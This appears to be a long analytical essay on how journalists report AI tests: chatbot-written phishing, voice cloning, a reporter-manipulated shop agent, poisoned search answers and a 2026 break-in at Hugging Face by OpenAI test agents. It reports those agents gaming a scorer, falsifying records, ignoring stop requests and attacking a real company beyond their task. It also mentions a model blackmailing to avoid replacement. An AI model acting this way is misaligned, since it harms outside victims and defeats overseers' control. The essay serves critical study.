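Each volunteer got between one and three emails. Anyone who clicked on a link saw a page that explained the study and asked a few questions. The researchers took no money or bank details. Twelve people clicked, or about 11%. One of them, Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts, though he told Reuters he didn't really need one.

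### What the clicks measure

A transcript shows only that a chatbot will write a scam email. For the email to do harm, someone has to receive it, believe it, click, enter their details and lose money. Readers of a transcript have to guess how often this would happen, and they are poor judges, partly because they already know the email is a scam. Heiding and the reporters measured part of this by testing emails on the kind of people scammers often target.

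The test measured only whether participants clicked. Heiding and Lermen write that the emails "compromised" 11% of them, but nobody entered a password or card number, and some of the twelve who clicked might have become suspicious at that point.

With only 108 people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 6% to 18%. The study's design could also have raised or lowered the rate. Reuters acknowledges that picking the most persuasive emails may have raised it, though a criminal would pick them too. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been warier than usual, because they knew they were in a study of emails and got several within a few days.

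The 11% in the Reuters article is the share of people who clicked, but the 5.8% it cites soon after, from the security firm Proofpoint, is the share of emails that succeeded. Proofpoint's clients had sent their own employees millions of test scam emails. The two figures therefore don't show that AI-written emails work twice as well. Heiding sent 268 emails and got 12 clicks, or 4.5% per email, slightly below Proofpoint's figure. Even this comparison is still rough, because office workers and retired people get different emails and have different habits.

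The experiment can't rank the chatbots either. Meta AI's emails got eight of the twelve clicks, Grok's three and Claude's one, while ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's got none. The test used only nine emails, so a chatbot's score may depend on whether its emails offered a discount or described a charity. Reuters warns readers not to compare the chatbots, but Heiding and Lermen call Meta's models the most successful.

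### The missing human-written emails

AI wrote all the emails in the test. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written scams can fool elderly people, as human-written ones have for decades, but it doesn't measure uplift. Measuring uplift would have required a comparison group who got human-written emails, and far more volunteers. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 11% and 6% would have required about 480 people in each group.

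An earlier study that Heiding led did include human-written emails, and Reuters reports that ChatGPT's could be just as effective on university students. If that is also true of elderly people, a chatbot helps a scammer mainly by saving time and money. Reuters stresses how cheaply a chatbot can produce endless variations, but that matters less if a criminal can write one good email and send a million copies.

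Heiding and Lermen answer that many defences detect scams by matching them to known ones, so a million different emails may get through where a million copies would not. They also expect chatbots to help scammers work in foreign languages and keep up a conversation for weeks. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

Some of the best evidence that chatbots help scammers came from interviews. Three former forced labourers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write replies to victims. Scammers presumably use it because it helps them, but nobody knows how much more money they take as a result.

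Google was the only company to announce a change. After Reuters told it what Gemini had written, Google said it had retrained the chatbot but declined to say how. Meta called the problem "an industry-wide challenge". Anthropic said that phishing violates its usage policy and that it may suspend offenders. OpenAI declined to comment on the results but said it works to identify and stop scammers. xAI, which makes Grok, and DeepSeek did not reply.

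### A cloned voice at the bank

In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI-generated copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account by phone, a test he described in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He made the copy for free by uploading about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a company whose software imitates voices. Lloyds let customers into their accounts by phone if they gave their date of birth and spoke a set phrase. The bank's system rejected the copy several times but accepted it after some adjustments, giving Cox access to his balance and recent transactions.

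Cox used his own account, so he put nobody else's money at risk. His test showed only that a synthetic copy of one person's voice could fool one bank's voice check. He reported his failed attempts and included Lloyds's response. The bank said it knew of no fraud against its customers involving a synthetic voice, and that voice checks had greatly reduced phone-banking fraud. Despite the article's headline, Cox concluded that most customers were probably still better off with the voice check.

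On 4 May, ten weeks after Cox's article, Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to JP Morgan Chase, Bank of America and four other banks, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. In his letter to TD Bank, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2023), Brown cites Cox's test and a similar one by a Wall Street Journal reporter. He says the software produced the clips needed to "easily access a bank account", but does not mention Cox's failed attempts.

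The letter also mentions that in 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother fooled HSBC's voice check without any software. Few bank customers have a twin, so cheap voice cloning lets many more people exploit this weakness. In July, Brown and other senators took the matter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Democratic Senators urge CFPB to look at risks created by voice cloning* (2023).

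Brown's letters went to American banks, but Cox had fooled a British one, Lloyds. The *Voice ID* pages of Lloyds and Halifax, which belongs to the same group, still offered the service in 2026. Halifax lets callers transfer money by phone and tells them that nobody else can use the service "since your voice is unique". Lloyds said in 2023 that it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices. These may work, but customers can't tell unless someone repeats the test.

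### A vending machine run by Claude

Anthropic proposed the test that The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025. Andon Labs, a start-up that works with Anthropic, set up a snack cabinet and a fridge in the newsroom. Claudius, a customised version of Claude instructed to make a profit, ordered the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. The columnist Joanna Stern stocked the shelves.

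Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, and many of them tried to talk Claudius out of its money. It gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second AI agent as chief executive. After one reporter forged board minutes, both agents agreed to make everything free again.

The test put little at risk beyond the shop's stock, and the newspaper returned the PlayStation. The greater risk was to the newspaper's independence, because Anthropic had suggested the test and supplied the models, and its partner had built the equipment. Anthropic also got dozens of red-teamers for only the cost of some snacks. Logan Graham, who leads its red team, said that earlier models would have done far worse. By that comparison, even the shop's bankruptcy was evidence of progress. He also said that this model had fewer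 guardrails than the public version. Stern reported all of this, so readers could judge how far the result applied to Claude in ordinary use.

Claudius's customers were trying to ruin it, so its losses are weak evidence of how it would manage an ordinary shop. An earlier version had also lost money in Anthropic's office, where Anthropic says employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic says that shop later became profitable, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that deep flaws in the agents' autonomy remained.

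Anthropic treated the newsroom failures as a list of things to fix. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists the test as an incident in which an AI agent "reportedly caused financial losses". That is true, but the losses came from an experiment meant to find out how the agent could fail. Like the OECD's entry on the House briefing, the database's entry makes a test look like an accident.

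### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether he could get chatbots to repeat a false claim. A search specialist had told him that companies were influencing chatbots' answers by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain wrote one on his personal site that ranked technology journalists by their performance in an invented hot dog eating contest in South Dakota, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI-generated search summaries were repeating the ranking as fact. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

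Germain chose a silly subject partly because he thought it might be unethical to name himself the best technology reporter. The real colleagues on his list had given him permission to use their names. Unlike the volunteers in the phishing study, members of the public who asked about the contest had not agreed to take part, but believing the answer would do them little harm.

Answers about this subject were also unusually easy to manipulate. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for it, so Germain had no competition. His result doesn't show that one web page could change the answer to a question about vaccines, which thousands of sources cover. He told Scientific American that he had also found AI answers drawing on a company's fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial advice. Those examples are better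 evidence of harm because customers might rely on the answers.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain attributes this to the BBC having already published his story, which repeated the claim while calling it false and so gave the chatbots another source. If he is right, publishing the test changed the results, and anyone who wants to repeat it needs a new lie. Germain had already prepared one about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. When the magazine's interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's summary named two of his invented officers.

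In May 2026 Google revised its spam rules to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change with the BBC's investigation, but Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. The rules may also do little until Google can detect the manipulation.

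### Reporting a test that somebody else ran

Most reporters who write about AI tests did not run them and have to rely on somebody else's account. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) is the best-known guidance for them. Kapoor and Narayanan examined more than 50 articles from five news organisations. Their introduction to the checklist, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, published by AI as Normal Technology, includes the example of a CNN article headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". Fewer than 1% of the papers on such tools had followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the article said this was the real message of the study it covered.

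Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their list of pitfalls two months before ChatGPT came out. They had mainly oversold products in mind, but several of the pitfalls apply equally to frightening tests. Reporters may leave out the human labour behind a result, as many did with the GPT-4 CAPTCHA story. They may also treat a company's researchers as neutral parties, give a percentage without its uncertainty, or put the limitations at the end.

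Their first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon may. Avoiding this was good advice in 2022, but a reporter who followed it strictly in 2026 would have trouble describing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A better rule now is to say what the system did by itself and what people did for it.

Other guidance is more general. Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidance on covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask how well a tool performs, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. In a guide for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen warn against hype and tell reporters to question the data. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* reproduces the guide's quote from the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who says that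 reporters who simply repeat a developer's claims become "a PR machine". Reporters who simply repeat a developer's claim that its product is dangerous can also end up promoting it.

Together with the four tests, this guidance suggests five facts that a report on an AI test should state:

- who built the set-up, and what people did during the test;
- how many times the testers tried, and how often they failed;
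- which version of the model they used, and whether its safeguards were those of the public product;
- what they compared the result with, such as a person without AI;
- who outside the test checked the result.

Gizmodo's headline, "You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything", shows how much can get lost.

| Fact | What the headline suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Anybody can do it, on any subject | A reporter wrote about a contest he had invented |
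| Attempts | It always works | Hot dogs and hula-hooping worked, but a rival's later attempt failed |
| Version | ChatGPT in general | The public ChatGPT and Google's search summaries, in early 2026 |
| Comparison | None | Experts told Germain that such tricks no longer fooled ordinary search engines |
| Outside check | None | An interviewer got the hula-hooping answer from Google herself |

The word "Anything" in Gizmodo's headline is wrong by the article's own account, since Gizmodo explains in the second paragraph why this subject was so easy. Gizmodo could not have fit five facts into a headline or known about later attempts, but "Reporter fools ChatGPT about a hot-dog contest he made up" would have been accurate and just as funny.

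### What to leave out

A reporter whose test succeeds has to deal with what Bostrom calls information hazards. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for teaching journalism, devotes a module to malicious uses of AI. Readers and criminals mostly need different details. The five facts above wouldn't help anyone write a scam, but the exact wording that got past a refusal might, and readers don't need that wording to understand that the safeguards were weak.

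Reuters printed some of that wording, along with a chatbot's advice on when to send the emails. This probably did little harm, since the requests were crude and real scammers were already using chatbots. Printing extracts from the scam emails was easier to justify, because the extracts can help elderly readers recognise similar emails.

The balance is different for a biological weapon, because one correct detail could matter far more and seeing it would protect nobody. In that case, a reporter could show the full results in confidence to an independent specialist and publish only the verdict, much as GAO asked a bomb squad commander about its devices.

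Reporters can also give a company time to fix a fault before they publish. Google said it had retrained Gemini before the Reuters article appeared. Germain also contacted the companies, which told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He published while the fault remained and told Scientific American's listeners that they "could do this at home".

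## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 compared with earlier demonstrations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. Most of the demonstrations since 2017 had used an invented victim or none at all, whereas Hugging Face was a real victim and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

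### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had received an impossible task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with each other came from those 198.

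The agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. On 11 July they turned to Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

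OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Agents that already had the right answer went on to attack another company "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI puts it.

About 95% of the 700 agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. They also read each other's messages, so they were not 700 independent trials of whether a model would take part in such an attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, though at least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. If OpenAI launched at least 10,000 agents, at most 7% of them attacked Hugging Face. The 90% and 7% figures both come from one unusual week at one company.

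The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. A later account in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. But OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Intruders who wanted to do harm could have done much more with that access. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems until a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate.

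Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, according to a company disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July.

### Next to the staged cases

The table compares the attack with three earlier tests. In one, GPT-4 hired a worker, in another it traded shares for a fictional firm, and in the third Claude threatened an engineer.

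| | Hired worker (2023) | Share trader (2023) | Blackmail (2025) | Hugging Face (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A real person | A simulated market | An invented engineer | A real company |
| Apparent aim | Finish the task | Make money for the firm | Avoid replacement and protect a goal | Pass a test by fooling its scorer |
| What people contributed | A hint, an account and the typing | Pressure and an illegal tip | A plot with few other ways out | Impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and missed warnings |
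| Damage | A stranger deceived | None | None | Private data and credentials exposed |

The demonstrations had anticipated the motive fairly well. Each of these models was pursuing something its instructions or training had given it, and did harm because the harm looked useful. None showed any hatred of people. Apollo's share trader and Claude had also continued after acknowledging they were doing wrong. At Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that its plan was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face and paused, until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

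Critics of the blackmail test had objected that it blocked every legitimate way out. OpenAI accidentally created a similar situation when it gave agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. The agents could have given up, but OpenAI found that they rarely did. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, because an ordinary mistake in setting up a test can also leave an agent with no good way to succeed. How often this happens in offices that use AI agents is still unknown.

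The earlier demonstrations were wrong about who would act and why. They usually showed one model under threat, either with a secret to keep or about to be replaced. The agents in July were trying to get a pass mark, not defend themselves, and some deliberately ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. *Slaughterbots* showed a swarm, but its drones did exactly what their owner wanted. *AI 2027* came closer by having a company's models pursue aims of their own, but its Agent-4 sought control of the future.

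The agents also tried to cover their tracks, which sounds like the scheming that Apollo and others had warned about. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 7% of the transcripts they studied contained records that an agent had falsified, though only in small and obvious trials. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is some comfort, although a record falsified to deceive the scorer misleads a human reader just as well.

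No earlier demonstration had shown a company failing to follow up on warning signs. A film about that would probably not have got 70 million views, but it would have been a better forecast. A team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this failure its headline.

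### Who checked the story

The attack left many records, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled most of them. The seven questions that METR and Redwood agreed on with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, spoke to nine researchers, and say they noted any other important removals by OpenAI.

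The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That was too much for people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They found mistakes and bias toward the agents in its work, and could not rule out deliberate deception. Their account is still the best available, and much more open than a company's statement alone, but it relies heavily on a model involved in the attack.

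The two published accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Since many agents already had their answers, the second explanation fits better.

### The press and the transcripts

Hugging Face first announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI admitted five days later that the agent was its own. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) accurately presented the attack as a cybersecurity risk.

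Some early reports described the agents' behaviour more charitably than later evidence supported. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Four weeks later Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. Fortune could not have known this in July because the agents' reasoning was still private.

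On 26 August OpenAI and the outside investigators published extracts from that reasoning and from the message board. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others. Newspapers reprinted such passages, and a columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, complained that the papers did so to highlight the agents' "sinister" intent.

The extracts are real evidence, and they are how anyone knows that some agents had doubts. But they are the most quotable few lines from an enormous amount of text, and an AI model did much of the searching. Wijk and colleagues warn that its selection may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI's extracts include agents obstructing each other and ignoring requests to stop, which makes the swarm look badly organized. Readers who see only the excited lines will miss this and think the agents were conspiring.

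### Coxon and the turn to extinction

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The announcement had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

In the same thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, Coxon made a more limited point about the Hugging Face attack, calling it a warning shot that had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* observes that "the extinction line is the one that traveled". That line also reached the entertainment site Comic Sands, in *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

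The qualifications did not spread as widely. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who had backed him with his own estimate of more than 10%, wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. A break-in by agents trying to pass a test is evidence that companies can lose control of AI agents. Human extinction would require much more capable systems and many further steps, and the July events do not show how likely those steps are.

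### A briefing for reporters

The Science Media Centre in Spain (SMC Spain), which puts journalists in touch with scientists, held a briefing on the subject on 18 September. Editors had been asking reporters whether any of this was true, and three AI researchers answered that question. SMC Spain published an account of the briefing four days later, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026).

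Ramón López de Mántaras saw marketing, distraction and "an attempt to shirk responsibility". He objected to describing models in human terms because this makes the technology look more powerful to investors and customers. Senén Barro said there was no basis for claiming the world was on the brink of an existential risk, but he thought the cybersecurity risks were serious. He compared AI companies to car makers who build bigger engines while nobody improves the roads. Nuria Oliver was more worried about present systems because they can behave dangerously in ways nobody foresees.

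The briefing was useful to a reporter on deadline, mainly because Barro and Oliver separated the existing danger from the predicted one. Barro also said that the companies, not AI, were getting out of hand. The missed warnings at OpenAI only partly support him, because the agents chose their target without human direction. On extinction, the briefing could offer reporters only three more expert opinions to set against Hubinger's.

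### Did a real event persuade the sceptics?

Mint's columnist reads the Hugging Face story as publicity for companies that are about to sell shares. He adds that nobody telling the story blames a particular company, but the headline he quotes in his first sentence names OpenAI. The order of events also weakens his reading. Hugging Face discovered the attack, announced it and reported it before OpenAI said anything, and a company planning a stunt would not usually leave the announcement to its victim. His claim that OpenAI benefits from looking responsible afterwards is more plausible. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and spread the blame by writing that other companies' models would soon be as capable.

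A real event can address some doubts that a demonstration can't. Steven Byrnes had noted that some optimists simply trust companies to keep dangerous models in check, and in July at least one company failed to do so. The attack also affected people who were already worried. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and admitted being surprised.

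The general public seems to have changed its mind much less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated a question from March, and The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) gives the March result. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* compares Reuters/Ipsos polls from August and September. The results on the pace of AI come from different pollsters, and appear in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which covers the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October.

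| Opinion among Americans in 2026 | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew and YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February, 71% in May | 64% in September |

The only rise is three points between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls, both of which were taken after the break-in. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Quinnipiac's figure had risen more, by 11 points, in the year before March, when no agents had yet attacked Hugging Face.

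These questions may be too broad to show the effect of one event. Someone who already thought AI did more harm than good could learn a lot from the attack and still give the same answer. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival, but more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%), even after a summer of news about such agents.

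People can also be concerned about AI without panicking. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published on 18 September, covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, which people can believe without being terrified. Before the break-in, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that in mid-September Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

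The partisan gap over the pace of AI may have widened during 2026. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the September figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. The pollsters and the wording differ, which may explain part of the change, but President Trump had also spent September arguing against a slowdown, and this may have influenced his supporters. The newspaper also quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control AI. Stuart Russell has objected to the *Terminator* comparison, and Witte's work on fear appeals addresses the kind of helplessness Theusch described.

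### Congress and the courts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The investigators' reports came out five weeks later, so the bill's sponsors could not yet have known why the agents had broken in.

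A second wave of responses came in the week Coxon resigned. Scripps News reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. Scripps ties these moves to both the break-in and Coxon, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

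Unlike the earlier demonstrations, the attack had a victim, which raised the question of who should be held responsible. Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion. He compared the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. The comparison holds up to a point, but Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's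 computers, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The next day Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, which Sam Altman had declined to attend. Two of the witnesses had spent years trying to show politicians that something like this could happen. Marius Hobbhahn, who had presented the insider-trading experiment at Bletchley Park, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." The other, Daniel Kokotajlo, had led the work on *AI 2027*.

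The senators Liu quotes argued about whether China would restrain its AI, a question that the events at Hugging Face could not settle. They did not argue about whether AI agents could do such things. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, feared that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

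They agreed more on liability. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm said new legislation would help because criminal laws usually require proof that a human intended the act, which is hard to find when an agent picked the target. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. His rule would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which did none of these things.

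The Straits Times pointed out in September that quick action was unlikely because Trump favoured fast development and the House was in recess until November.

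## What experiments and surveys have measured in audiences

Researchers can test how a warning affects ordinary people by showing it to a group picked at random, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups' answers. It is harder to find out what changed a senator's mind, because senators hear from many people and rarely explain their decisions.

People who argue over whether demonstrations "work" often have different effects in mind. A demonstration could change four things:

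- knowledge, or how accurately people understand what AI systems can do and under what conditions;
- worry, or how likely and how serious they think the harm is;
- trust, whether in AI systems, in the companies that make them or in the people giving the warning;
- action, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator or using a chatbot differently.

A single news report can make people more worried and less informed. This probably happened to people who read in Raw Story that Anthropic's latest model had planned a kidnapping, since the plan seems to have come from a different model with its safeguards removed.

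Most researchers have measured worry, which takes only a question or two. Many also ask about support for regulation, but expressing support falls well short of action because it requires no effort or sacrifice from the respondent.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public discussion of risk, treats the editorial as typical of critics who think extinction gets too much attention. These critics predict that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs, which researchers can test.

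Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the groups read different content in similar prose. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

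The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
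| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one measured if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, about three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

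The extinction headlines raised worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although a ten-point version of the same question gave weaker evidence. They did not consistently lower worry about present harms. The result that best supports the critics came from May, when readers of extinction headlines thought present harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. Participants in June thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

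The paper's title fairly summarizes what happened to the ratings, but attention can shift without anybody worrying less. A newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on fraud. Ratings don't capture this competition, because a participant can give every risk a ten. Testing whether long-term risks draw attention away from present ones would mean counting articles, hearings or research grants. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes puts the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

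Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is much closer to action than a rating is. The main text of their article focuses on the ratings and omits the petition results.

### Worry after an article or a talk

Two studies from 2026 gave people more to read or hear than five headlines, though neither had as good a comparison group.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their views on AI before and after reading several pages about it, mainly to test the effect of wording. Some read that a language model "thinks" and "makes decisions", while others read nearly the same text with such words removed. The difference had little or no immediate effect on their views. Ramón López de Mántaras, who objected to such language at the Spanish briefing for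 reporters, may still be right about its effect on investors, or on people who read it for years.

To check that one session could change opinions, the researchers had 97 of the participants, in what they called the Doomsday condition, read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, and it mostly favoured no change in their views on who should take the blame for harms.

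A Bayes factor of 147,000 means that the answers almost certainly changed, but it doesn't measure how much. The result on safety testing is also weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have invited gloomier answers. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times, so that result is more reliable.

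In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections raised by Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department. They surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

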